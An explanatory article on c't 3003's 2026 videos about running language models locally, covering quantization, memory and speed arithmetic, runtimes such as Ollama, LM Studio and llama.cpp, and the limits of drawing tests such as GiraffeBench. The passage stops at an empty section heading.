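# Jan-Keno Janssen's videos on running language models on your own computer

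## The videos and what it means to run a model locally

Jan-Keno Janssen is an editor at c't, a German computer magazine from the Hannover publisher heise medien, and one of the presenters of its video channel, c't 3003. In 2026 the channel published several episodes on running language models at home. A language model is a program that continues a text, which lets it answer questions, translate or write code. Most people use one through a website or an app, and the computing happens in a company's data centre. The local models in these episodes run on the user's own hardware.

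heise medien (2026) tells advertisers that the magazine's readers range from gamers to IT managers. The channel is looser in tone than the magazine. heise medien's *YouTube*, a page for potential sponsors, describes the videos as "sometimes silly, but always technically sound" and names Janssen, Lukas Rumpler, Sahin Erengil and Pascal Schewe as the four editors who make them. More than 60 colleagues at c't contribute expertise. A video of ten to twenty minutes appears every Friday, and local AI is one subject among many, from the Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) to electric scooters. The channel also carries the video version of c't 4004, a weekly podcast that heise medien's *The Best Buddies podcast* advertises as "opinionated".

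Janssen has been with the channel from early on. A joke interview in c't (2023), set in 2062, has him celebrating its fortieth anniversary, which puts its start in 2022. The 2025 sponsor sheet, heise medien's *c't 3003* (2025), still described the team as the video makers "around Jan-Keno Janssen". The audience has grown quickly, from 149,000 YouTube subscribers in October 2024 (heise medien's *c't 3003 Sponsoring*, 2024) to 191,000 in the 2025 sheet and 234,000 on the current advertising page. The publisher's general heise & c't channel has 166,000.

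heise uses its own video site as well as YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The site runs on PeerTube, free software that lets anyone host videos without a large platform.

### Who pays for the channel

heise sells the opening of each video. For €6,200 a company gets up to 30 seconds at the start; for €8,200 it gets about a minute, with the product on screen. heise medien recommends the cheaper package for software and the dearer one for hardware. An episode has one sponsor at most, and under the 2025 terms the sponsor can approve its segment before the broadcast. With about 70,000 views in the first four weeks, the cheaper package costs roughly €89 per thousand views. If heise sold the dearer one every Friday at list price, it would take in a little over €420,000 a year before agency commission, though a price list is no record of sales.

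heise medien's *heise online ImpactMedia Ratecard* (2026) also offers advertising space in a weekly newsletter, "c't 3003 Hype", which has about 6,000 contacts. The presenters are magazine editors, not independent YouTubers. In the joke interview, Janssen recalls that he advertised jobs on the team as "YouTube mit Tarifgehalt" (YouTube on a union-scale salary).

The description of heise online's *Ich habe einen KI-Benchmark gebaut*, the December 2026 episode, names no sponsor but links near the top to a video on how the channel finances itself. Sponsors have the right to approve their own segments, but not the journalism that follows. Still, heise seeks sponsorship from makers of hardware and software, which the channel also tests, and a viewer weighing its advice on a graphics card may want to know who paid for the first minute.

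### The episodes on local AI

Five episodes from the second half of 2026 deal with local models. Most of the dates come from Christian Spaan, who reposts videos on s3n🧩net, a blog about open-source software. Each of those videos was released on or before the date of its repost.

- End of August: heise online's *Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe* ("What I have learned about local AI") is a first-person stocktaking, with a description that opens with advice on which model to use at which memory size. Spaan (2026), in *Was ich über lokale KI gelernt habe*, reposted it on 1 September.
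- October: Spaan (2026), in *Mein EIGENER Sprachassistent* ("My OWN voice assistant"), lists the chapters of an episode on building a voice assistant with the home-automation software Home Assistant, including one on adding a local language model.
- Early November: heise online's *Lokale KI: Das läuft auf DEINEM Rechner* ("Local AI: this runs on YOUR computer") is the most systematic of the five. Its chapters, which Spaan (2026), in *Lokale KI*, reproduced on 7 November, run from memory and measurements on test machines to installation and the differences between Linux, Windows and macOS.
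- Mid-November: s3n🧩net's *Home Assistant mit KI*, posted on 13 November, covers an episode in which AI controls a smart home, both locally and through the cloud.
- December: *Ich habe einen KI-Benchmark gebaut* ("I built an AI benchmark") presents GiraffeBench, a home-made test for comparing models.

The credits name the people behind two of these videos. heise online credits Janssen with the concept, editorial work and presenting of the December episode, and Schewe with the video editing. Rumpler conceived and edited the mid-November one. Since Janssen is not the only editor who makes episodes on this subject, the "I" in the August title could refer to a colleague, and it is safest to attribute the other three videos to the channel. This account draws on the full description, chapters and credits for December, the chapter lists for October and November, and the title and opening lines of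 the description for August. None of these is a transcript, so they show what an episode covers but not what anyone argues on camera.

### Downloading: open weights and open source

The description of the August episode recommends a model in terms a newcomer cannot be expected to understand: "Nutzt Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B (Q4_K_M), zum Beispiel mit OpenCode" ("Use Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B (Q4_K_M), for example with OpenCode"). Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 3.6 is the version. The rest describes the model's size, how it computes, how the numbers in its file are compressed, and a program to use it with.

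HTW Berlin's *Lokale KI* (2026), a beginner's guide from a university of applied sciences, describes three steps: install a free program, download a model once, and then use it, offline if you like. The downloaded file contains the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers produced by training. Together they determine how the model continues a text. The "35b" in the name means the model has 35 billion parameters.

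Only some developers let the public download this file. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. CorrelAid's *Wir haben AGI zuhause* ("We have AGI at home"), a talk on running models oneself, lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples, and names the website Hugging Face as the main place to get models. The speaker puts "open" in quotation marks, which seems fair because the licences differ a good deal. According to the talk, Llama 4's licence rules out commercial operation in the EU, while gpt-oss's is very permissive.

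Open-source AI is a stricter standard that requires the training code, information about the training data and a free licence as well as the weights. With only the weights, you can run and modify a model, but you cannot find out what texts it was trained on or repeat the training. A privacy guide hosted by Hack Liberty uses the phrase "truly open-source" only for models whose training data the public can inspect, and gives OLMoE, from the research institute Ai2, as an example.

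Everyday usage is much less careful. The University of Zurich's *AI on Your Laptop*, an introduction for researchers, uses the term "open-source models" under a title that gives DeepSeek and Llama as examples, although neither developer releases its training data. Without further evidence, a reader can therefore assume only that a model described as open source has available weights.

### Loading: memory and quantization

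The runtime is the program that loads the weights and does the computing. The common ones are Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. Ollama is available as a simple app or a terminal command, and HTW Berlin estimates that the whole set-up takes a few minutes.

When the user starts a model, the runtime copies the weights from the disk into memory, because a disk is far too slow to read from at every step. The weights are best kept in GPU memory. On an ordinary PC, this is the fast memory on the graphics card. If the processor and the graphics unit share memory, it is the part that the graphics unit can use. If the weights do not fit, the runtime can leave part of them in the slower main memory, but the model then answers more slowly.

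How much room the weights take is a matter of multiplication:

size in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, 35 billion weights take up 70 GB, which is more than almost any home graphics card holds. Quantization reduces the size by storing each weight with fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat.

In the usual schemes, software divides the weights into blocks, typically of 32. It stores a scale *s* and an offset *m* for each block. For each weight *w*, it stores only a small whole number *q*, chosen so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q* + *m*. With four bits, *q* can take sixteen values, so the software rounds every weight in the block to the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced points. The error in any single weight is small, but the rounding affects billions of weights throughout the model.

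Q4_K_M, the tag in the channel's recommendation, is a popular format of this kind. The 4 stands for four bits, the K for a family of methods and the M for the medium variant, which keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. With the scales and offsets included, the average is a little under five bits per weight. Hedy AI, a company whose app offers local models, lists a 20.6 GB file for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in a variant of this format. That is about 4.7 bits per weight and less than a third of the original size.

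A model needs at least as much memory as its file size. The runtime also stores intermediate results for every piece of text in the conversation, so memory use grows as the conversation gets longer. Slides from the University of Cologne (2025) accordingly list context length and prompt length as factors, along with model size and quantization. They also note that using a model takes far less hardware than fine-tuning it (training it further on one's own data).

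### Computing: one token after another

A language model does not handle letters or words as such. The runtime first cuts the user's text into tokens, pieces that are often parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes, for every token in that vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

p(next token | all tokens so far)

The runtime picks one of the likely candidates, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The model can process the user's prompt in large batches, since all of it is there from the start, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. This is why replies appear bit by bit.

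An ordinary model uses all its weights for each new token, and the hardware has to fetch them from memory every time. Memory speed therefore often limits writing speed more than processor speed does. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Its developers split large parts of the network into many smaller sub-networks, the "experts", and add a selector that picks a few of them for each token. "A3B" means that about 3 billion of the 35 billion weights are active at a time. The model writes much faster than an ordinary one of the same size, but it does not need less memory, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token.

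On its own, this loop produces only text. To read a file or run a command, the model needs a harness, the last piece of the recommendation. OpenCode is one, and the December episode's description links to another, the Pi Coding Agent. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens it and adds its contents to the text, and the model continues from there. With a harness, a model can work through a task in many such steps, and people usually call this setup an agent.

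### The same loop in the cloud

A cloud model also generates its answer token by token from weights in fast memory, but on a machine the user doesn't own. The user's computer sends the prompt over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and send back the answer. The user never holds the weights, usually needs an account, and depends on the provider to keep offering that model. The provider supplies the hardware, which can hold models many times larger than a home computer can. With a local model, the prompt doesn't have to leave the machine and the downloaded file keeps working without a connection, but the user has to supply the memory and electricity and be patient while the model runs.

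An open-weight model counts as local only when it runs on the user's own hardware, but it can also run on other machines. Heidelberg University's *Info page Large Language Models* describes YoKI, an internal platform where members of the university use several open models that run on neither their own laptops nor a commercial chatbot's servers. For people whose computers are too weak, the Cologne slides suggest a shared academic computing centre or rented servers at Hugging Face.

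## Choosing a model that fits the computer

In the August description, heise online recommends Qwen-3.6-35b-A3B in Q4_K_M for computers with 16 GB of fast memory and treats 24 GB as a separate case. By early November, the channel was recommending two newer models. The November description links to Qwen 3.8-27b, "ebenfalls empfohlen" (also recommended), and to Strata, a runtime for the much larger Qwen 3.8 Flash Next.

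Newer releases explain only part of the change. On Sunday 16 August, Willison (2026) called the 27B model "Friday's big release" in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, so it was about two weeks old when the August episode recommended an older model for 16 GB. The likely reason is that the 27B model is an ordinary (dense) model rather than a mixture of experts. It has fewer weights than the 35B model, but it runs far worse on a card with slightly too little memory.

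### How much memory a model needs

According to the chapter list Spaan reproduced, the November episode spends just over two minutes on memory and quantization. The basic estimate of the memory a model needs is the size of its weights in gigabytes (billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8), plus room for the context.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives about 4.5 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, while RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* uses 4.89. The published file sizes support the higher figure. At 4.85 bits per weight, 27 billion weights take 16.4 GB and 35 billion take 21.2 GB. The Q4_K_M file that Willison tried in *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) was 16.8 GB, and InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* lists 22.1 GB for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. The slightly more compressed Q4_K_S version is 20.9 GB, according to *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, a short online note about the model.

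The small differences arise partly because model names round the number of weights. The unquantized 27B model, for example, is 55.6 GB, which at 16 bits per weight means 27.8 billion weights. Publishers also choose which weights to keep at higher precision, so two files with the same label can differ by a gigabyte or more.

A "16 GB" card holds about 17.2 GB, because memory makers count in powers of two. The 27B file would leave some 0.4 GB for everything else, including the picture on the screen. That isn't enough. The intermediate results that the runtime stores for each token fill two lists of numbers in every layer of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, an older model with 32 layers, each list has 1,024 numbers of two bytes:

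2 lists × 32 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore takes about 1.1 GB of memory. Recent Qwen models use less. When InsiderLLM ran Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B with up to 8,192 tokens on a 24 GB card, memory use peaked at 22.8 GB, about 0.6 GB above the file size.

Long contexts still use a lot of memory. In *I Tried to Run Qwen at 160K Context on a 16GB GPU*, NJannasch got the 35B version of Qwen 3.5 to run with a context of 160,000 tokens, but preferred a 9B model for the job.

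The number in a model's name can also mislead. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a guide from a company that publishes quantized models, describes Flash Next as a 125B model. By the rule it should need 76 GB at 4.85 bits, yet Unsloth's 4-bit file is 111 GB. The unquantized version takes 355 GB, or about 177 billion weights. The 125B figure leaves out a large lookup table for short sequences of words. Qwen 4 35B-A3B, which came out on 3 December, also has such a table, which adds 20 billion weights to the 35 billion and brings the total to 35.2 GB at Q4_K_M. The table can stay in ordinary memory or on a solid-state drive (SSD), since the model needs only a few entries at a time. Even so, the file size on the download page is a better guide to whether a model will fit than the number in its name.

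### Why a 21 GB model can suit a 16 GB card

How much a model slows down when part of it sits in ordinary memory depends on how many weights the computer has to read for each token. Reading speed sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

For each token, the computer reads all 16.4 GB of the dense 27B model, but only about 3 billion weights, or 1.8 GB, of the 35B-A3B model. A modern PC's ordinary memory delivers roughly 100 GB/s, and a fast graphics card delivers roughly 1,000 GB/s.

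| Model | Ceiling at 100 GB/s | Ceiling at 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 27B | 6 tokens per second | 61 tokens per second |
| 35B-A3B | 55 tokens per second | 550 tokens per second |

Even running entirely from ordinary memory, the 35B-A3B model could nearly match the speed of the dense model on a fast card. If 14 of its 21 GB are on the card and the other 7 GB are in ordinary memory, each token needs on average 1.2 GB from the card, which takes 1.2 milliseconds, and 0.6 GB from ordinary memory, which takes 6 milliseconds. The total of about 7 milliseconds allows about 140 tokens per second. A dense 35B model split the same way would need 14 milliseconds per token for the part on the card and 70 for the part in ordinary memory. That is 84 milliseconds in total, or 12 tokens per second.

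Measurements support this, though the speeds are lower. InsiderLLM ran Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on an RTX 3060, a graphics card with only 12 GB, in a computer with 32 GB of ordinary memory. The model produced 39 tokens per second with the experts from 24 of its 40 layers in ordinary memory. A February newsletter from InsiderLLM (2026) reports 41 tokens per second for the model's predecessor, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, on a 16 GB card with a context of 100,000 tokens, and 5 to 6 on a processor alone. The August recommendation for 16 GB is sound, provided the computer has enough ordinary memory for the rest of the model.

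Real speeds fall short of the ceiling because reading weights is only part of the work and memory doesn't always reach its rated bandwidth. The 24 GB card in InsiderLLM's test, an RTX 3090, has a bandwidth of 936 GB/s, which would allow about 510 tokens per second, but InsiderLLM measured 173. At that rate a token takes 5.8 milliseconds, of which reading the active weights takes only about 2. The rest is spent reading the stored context, selecting experts, starting hundreds of small computations one after another and choosing the next token.

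Software also affects speed. In *Benchmarking Qwen 3.6 35B MoE (3B active) on an RTX 3090*, Thomas (2026) got just over 120 tokens per second from the same model on the same type of card, using a different 4-bit format and a standard Linux build of llama.cpp.

Multi-token prediction can beat the ceiling. The model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so it can produce more than one token each time it reads the weights. Unsloth reports that this makes Flash Next 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. But when InsiderLLM tried it with Qwen 4 35B-A3B on the RTX 3090, the model became up to 18% slower. This may be because different tokens often need different experts, so checking them together requires reading more weights.

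Tokens per second is also a poor guide to the wait if a model reasons at length before it answers. In *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a user reports that the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle on a high-end MacBook Pro. It wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output, at about 20 tokens per second, which is a usable speed for a short reply. Willison also complains about long reasoning in his title, and it is a drawback of the November recommendation on slower machines.

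### What stronger quantization costs

Anyone short of memory can also pick a more compressed version of the same model. At 3.5 bits per weight, the 35B model shrinks to about 15 GB, so the model and its context almost fit on a 16 GB card.

The loss grows quickly, though. If the weights in a block lie between −*a* and *a*, the gap between neighbouring values at *b* bits is

Δ ≈ 2*a* ÷ (2^*b* − 1)

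and the average squared rounding error is about Δ² ÷ 12. As Kurt points out, one bit more or less changes that error by a factor of about four.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested how quantization affects the answers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older relative of the model in the August advice. It compared the 16-bit original with 4-bit and 3-bit versions on six sets of problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning, and measured how long the model reasoned. GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ are three methods of choosing the rounded values.

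| Version | Average score | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 74.8 | – |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 74.6 | +3.7% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 74.1 | +14.4% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 77.3 | +3.9% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 74.7 | +19.0% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 68.4 | +32.8% |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 64.4 | +60.1% |

Most of the sets had only 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little, and the 4-bit HQQ version is unlikely to be better than the original. The drops of 6 and 10 points at 3 bits are harder to attribute to chance. The extra reasoning also matters, because it makes the user wait longer on a home computer. On one test with a 4B model, the 4-bit version took 292 seconds and the original 285, although 4-bit weights normally speed up each token by 20 to 40%.

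Quantization degrades small models the most. With AWQ at 3 bits, the 4B model's average score fell from 72.5 to 45.7, and its reasoning became almost four times as long.

None of these methods is Q4_K_M, but Kurt tested llama.cpp's own formats on Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest 3-bit version, Q3_K_S, lowered the average over five tests from 69.5 to 65.5, and the score on school mathematics problems from 77.6 to 68.3. The largest 3-bit version, Q3_K_L, is about 0.7 GB larger than Q3_K_S and lowered the average by only 0.7 points. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 76 combinations of model, method and precision, also finds that the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much a model degrades.

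At 2 bits, models start to fail at reasoning. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models often failed to work out how to solve a problem or to settle on an answer.

Four bits is therefore a sensible default, and going lower is better suited to large models. Unsloth, which made the compressed versions of Flash Next, measured how often each one picks the same next token as the original. The 111 GB file did so 92% of the time, the 90 GB file 88% and the 74.5 GB file 80%. Going from 88% to 92% therefore takes another 21 GB of memory, though a different token isn't necessarily a worse one.

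### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to load a model that is too large for the computer. If the model exceeds the GPU memory but fits in ordinary memory, a dense model slows to a few tokens per second. If it exceeds both, the runtime may stop with an out-of-memory error or keep fetching weights from the SSD. At 5 GB/s, a dense model that has to fetch 10 GB for each token takes two seconds per token, so a 300-token answer takes ten minutes. While this happens, the SSD is constantly busy and the GPU is mostly idle. A smaller quantization, a shorter context or a smaller model will help.

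The runtime Strata reads from the SSD by design. In *Strata*, its developer, Niko1221, promises that it can run Flash Next on "any consumer hardware". According to Bartlett (2026) in *Strata HotRod, Tested*, Strata supports only this model family, and it streams experts that don't fit in graphics memory from ordinary memory and the SSD. This can work because the model uses only about 6 billion weights per token. Bartlett also tested Strata HotRod, a modified version that is supposed to reach high speeds with about 30 GB of ordinary memory. On a 32 GB machine, it used so much memory while loading that Bartlett's safety stop ended the run.

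A model can run very slowly because of a setting rather than its size. When InsiderLLM forced the lookup table of a heavily compressed Qwen 4 onto the graphics card, the speed fell from 139 to 2.25 tokens per second. The default setting, which reads the table from disk when needed, avoids the problem.

The second mistake is to confuse a small model labeled "DeepSeek-R1" with the full R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. At 4.85 bits per weight, it needs about 407 GB. DeepSeek also had R1 write out solutions to many problems and trained much smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, a process known as distillation. Download menus and video titles often shorten the names of these smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to "DeepSeek-R1".

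A distilled model learns to write out its reasoning as R1 does, but it keeps the size and much of the knowledge of the model it was built on. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) classes the 1.5B version as a model fine-tuned on examples, separate from models that, like R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A model labelled R1 that downloads in minutes, runs on a laptop and gets simple facts wrong is probably a distilled version. A file of 1 to 5 GB cannot be R1, and the model's details will show a Qwen or Llama architecture. The full R1 can't be judged by disappointing results from such a file.

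### What the hardware costs

Memory has become the expensive part of such a computer. *Mein ChatGPT-Ersatz für die ganze Familie* ("My ChatGPT replacement for the whole family"; Eggers, 2026) describes a PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip and 128 GB of memory. The processor and graphics unit share this memory, and the graphics unit can use up to 96 GB of it. Eggers, a data journalist in Frankfurt, had bought the PC as a cheap alternative to Macs and large graphics cards. By October 2026, the AI boom had raised memory prices so much that the PC cost more than €4,000, twice its earlier price.

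Eggers runs Flash Next on it, compressed to 3 bits, and RigBase lists 69 tokens per second for that model on a machine of this type. Someone starting from nothing would therefore spend €4,000 to hold the larger November recommendation entirely in memory. Someone who already owns a gaming PC with a 16 GB card and 32 GB of ordinary memory can run the August recommendation without buying anything.

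## Installing the software and testing the model

In the November episode, the chapter on installing a runtime lasts less than a minute and a half and the chapter on test devices and measurements lasts more than seven minutes, according to the times that Spaan reproduced. Most users can likewise install the programs quickly but need longer to find out whether a model is good enough and fast enough.

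### Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp

The three common runtimes differ mainly in how many decisions they leave to the user. IUNO's *Local AI* (2026), the English counterpart of HTW Berlin's guide, recommends Ollama for servers and for anyone comfortable with a terminal. Ollama runs as a background service, and a single command downloads a model, loads it and opens a chat. People who prefer a browser window often add Open WebUI, a free chat interface. Bruneau's *Using AI Gemma 3 Locally with a Single CPU* (2025) describes this combination on a mini-computer, with a 12B model from Google.

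LM Studio lets users find, download and chat with models in one graphical program. In early 2025, heise online, the publisher's own news site, called this particularly easy on a Mac in its article *LM Studio allows testing of local DeepSeek models on Apple Silicon Macs*. LM Studio runs the models using llama.cpp or, on Macs, Apple's MLX software (*LM Studio*, 2025).

llama.cpp can also run by itself, which gives the user the most control. The beginner-friendly tools often lag behind it in speed and features, according to a guide that Briefly reposted, Briefly's *How to run LLMs on PC at home using Llama.cpp*.

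| | Ollama | LM Studio | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Simple app or terminal commands, with a background service | Graphical program | Terminal commands, with a chat page in the browser |
| Control | Sensible defaults, fewer settings | Common settings in menus | Nearly every setting |
| Licence | MIT (open source) | Closed source, free of charge | MIT (open source) |

A beginner loses little by starting with LM Studio and switching to llama.cpp later. Most of the files LM Studio downloads are in GGUF, llama.cpp's own format, so they still work after the switch.

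The episode descriptions on heise online name more specialised software, namely Strata and the harnesses OpenCode and Pi. The November installation chapter is titled "Runtime-Installation", which would fit any of the three general runtimes.

### From the download to the first task

Setting up llama.cpp takes two commands. The first, `winget install llama.cpp` on Windows or `brew install llama.cpp` on a Mac, installs the program. The second, `llama serve -hf` followed by a model's name on Hugging Face, downloads the model and starts a local server with a chat page, according to the instructions in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*. Trying several models fills the disk quickly. In LM Studio, heise online found downloads from 4 GB to more than 40 GB, which the program stores in the `.lmstudio` folder in the user's home directory.

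Disconnecting from the internet before asking the first question is a good way to check that the model is local, since Ollama also offers models that run on servers. A local model will answer without a connection.

The user next sets the context length, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. This has to be done before loading the model, because the runtime reserves memory for the context as it loads. Some set-ups start with only about 4,000 tokens, which is enough for a short chat but not for a harness, whose instructions and list of tools can use up several thousand tokens before the user types anything. Willison ran the older Qwen 3.6 27B with the option `-c 65536`, which sets the context to 65,536 tokens.

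The last step is to connect the harness. The local server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's cloud service, so a program written for the cloud can use a local model once it has a different address. topabaem, in *Qwen3.8-27B-STQ*, gives the settings for an agent program called OpenClaw: the address 127.0.0.1, by which a computer reaches itself, port 8080, and the name of the model. OpenCode needs the same information. A sensible first task is to have the agent create a text file in an empty folder and read it back. If that works, the model can call its tools, and no important file was at risk. (An agent with internet access can still send data out, even if its model is local.)

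A harness can be simple. In a comment that Willison quoted in June 2026, Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, said he uses a local model almost daily for small maintenance tasks. He runs it offline in Pi "with everything stripped" and uses a short prompt. He describes the work as "nothing really impressive" but helpful, which seems a realistic expectation for a first local agent.

### Devices, speeds and specialised runtimes

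The November episode covers testing before installation. It opens with almost three minutes on the state of the field, followed by two on a giraffe test and two on memory and quantization. It then spends seven minutes on the test devices and measurements. The chapter list doesn't give the machines or their speeds, but other people's measurements show why the subject needs that much time.

A reported speed means little without the runtime, the quantization and the context length. Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo* reports about 20 tokens per second on AMD's Strix Halo chip, while RigBase lists 69 for the same model on the same kind of machine. RigBase warns that results from different runtimes and quantizations aren't directly comparable. The fastest entry in its list is 342 tokens per second, from a computer with two Nvidia cards running a 3-bit version of the model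 on a runtime called Basalt. For the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, Tom's Hardware also blames "severe software and inference engine bottlenecks" that graphics memory alone can't overcome, in the headline of *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

There are also two speeds to measure, one for reading the prompt and one for writing the answer. Agents depend heavily on reading speed. At 200 tokens per second, a computer takes 100 seconds to read a 20,000-token file before it starts to answer.

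After the measurements and the installation, the episode spends about a minute and a half on "Spezialisierte Runtimes (Strata etc.)". A general runtime has to support hundreds of models on many kinds of hardware, whereas the developer of a specialised one can tune every computation for a single model family. Niko1221 offers Strata with a one-click installer for Windows and Linux and a local server that harnesses can connect to. It has an MIT licence and needs at least 32 GB of ordinary memory and about 80 GB of free disk space, according to CodeReport Global's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Local Inference* (2026), which gives both figures as minimums.

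A runtime built for one model is useful only as long as that model is. halogen is even more specialised, because its engine runs only Flash Next and only on Strix Halo. It uses its own file format, which llama.cpp can't load, so anyone who switches to halogen has to download about 110 GB again.

Speed claims can also be unreliable. The developer of Strata HotRod promises 50 to 70 tokens per second on a 12 GB card, but it failed to load when Bartlett tried it on a machine with that much video memory. It did run on an RTX 3090, but it was slower than the original Strata at every length that Bartlett could score under rules fixed in advance.

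The next chapter, about two minutes long, covers harnesses and agents, and the last covers the differences between Linux, Windows and macOS. Some of these differences come from the available software. LM Studio offers MLX only on Macs with Apple's own chips, where it makes better use of the shared memory, and Strata's installer doesn't support Macs. An MLX version of a model in LM Studio is therefore worth trying on a recent Mac, while the larger November recommendation is easier to set up on a Windows or Linux PC.

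### The giraffe test and GiraffeBench

The two-minute giraffe test from November became GiraffeBench 1.0, a benchmark with its own website, in December. Janssen's episode about it starts with the complaint "Es gibt zu viele LLMs" ("There are too many LLMs"), then covers examples, local models and several quantizations of Qwen 3.8 27B. He spends nearly ten minutes explaining how the benchmarking works and ends with ideas for version 2.0.

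Neither the description nor the chapter titles give the exact task, the scoring or the results. The name and the joke suggest that each model draws a giraffe, which would make the test similar to a well-known one with a pelican.

In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) asked 16 models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format whose files list circles, lines and other shapes with their coordinates as text. A browser turns the list into a picture. A language model can therefore draw by writing text, but it has to work out where each part goes without seeing the result. Anyone looking at the picture can immediately see mistakes such as misplaced legs.

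A drawing test appeals to home users mainly because it shows whether a particular file, with a given quantization and runtime, produces a finished answer on their own computer, and how long that takes. The scores in a league table usually come from models run on a server, with settings chosen by the tester.

### What a drawing can't show

In April 2026, Willison compared a pelican drawn by Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on a laptop with one by Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest model. Qwen's was better, but he doubted that the 21 GB model was more powerful or useful than Opus. Until then, models that drew better pelicans had tended to be more useful, and this result no longer fit that pattern.

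Chance is another difficulty, because the runtime picks each token partly at random and the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Suppose people prefer model A's drawing to model B's in 60% of all possible pairs. A ranking based on a single pair will then be wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote over eleven pairs will still be wrong 25% of the time, and it takes about 65 pairs to reduce the risk to 5%. One user's MacBook took 21 minutes to draw a pelican with Qwen 3.8 27B. At that speed, 65 pictures would take almost 23 hours.

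Scoring is also difficult, but OpenWeightBench's *Diagram → SVG* shows one way to make it less subjective. Models redraw a photographed diagram, and a program checks whether the file is valid and contains the expected labels. These checks make up 30% of the score, and a language model judges the rest by comparing the two pictures. A drawing of a giraffe has no labels to check, so most of its score would have to come from somebody's judgement. Hiding the models' names from the judge would at least prevent their reputations from affecting the score.

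Another risk is that a developer trains a model for the task. Willison chose the pelican in 2024 because such drawings were unlikely to be in the training data. The test has since become famous, and Alibaba's Qwen team has an internal benchmark for SVG drawings, described in LLM Stats' *QwenSVG*. A giraffe is a fresher subject than a pelican, but the models the channel recommends are no longer new to drawing in code. Testing more subjects would help, because a model that draws giraffes well and octopuses badly has probably learned to draw giraffes in particular. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) presents a project by Tom Gally that gave nine models 30 prompts, including one for an octopus playing a pipe organ.

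Comparing quantizations this way is harder still. ice-ice-bear's *Simon Willison's Granite 4.1 3B Pelican Gallery* (2026) discusses 21 versions of one small model, from 1.2 to 6.34 GB. Their pelicans were all about equally bad, so the test couldn't show how much compression reduces quality. With a stronger model, the test can make compression look less harmful than it is. In August, Willison got a favourite picture, with a fish in the bicycle's basket, from a version of a Qwen 3.8 model with a nominal 2 bits per weight. Models at that precision often fail at reasoning, so a charming picture is weak evidence that a heavily compressed file is fit for other work. Qwen 3.8 27B is at least strong enough to make a comparison worthwhile, but GiraffeBench would need many drawings per quantization to separate neighbouring ones.

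Artificial Analysis, which the December description links to, takes the opposite approach and combines the results of many standard tests into an Intelligence Index. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model's score was level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind those of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. The giraffe test could not establish this. But the index doesn't measure how a 16 GB file of the model behaves on a gaming PC, or whether it finishes. It is better suited to drawing up a shortlist, from which a user can then choose with a home test.

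For testing the model, tasks with a right answer are more useful than pictures. Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, built nearly 100 tests from questions the author had actually asked models, such as turning English sentences into database queries. Any home user can run a smaller version. In *Lokale LLMs als Code-Bug-Analysten* (2026) ("Local LLMs as analysts of code bugs"), a German user ran four local models in LM Studio on known programming errors. Qwen 3.8 27B solved seven of eight, though with so few cases its true success rate could be from about 53% to 98%. On one file, the model failed to finish in any of three attempts, a practical problem that a ranking would hide.

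### Faults and their signs

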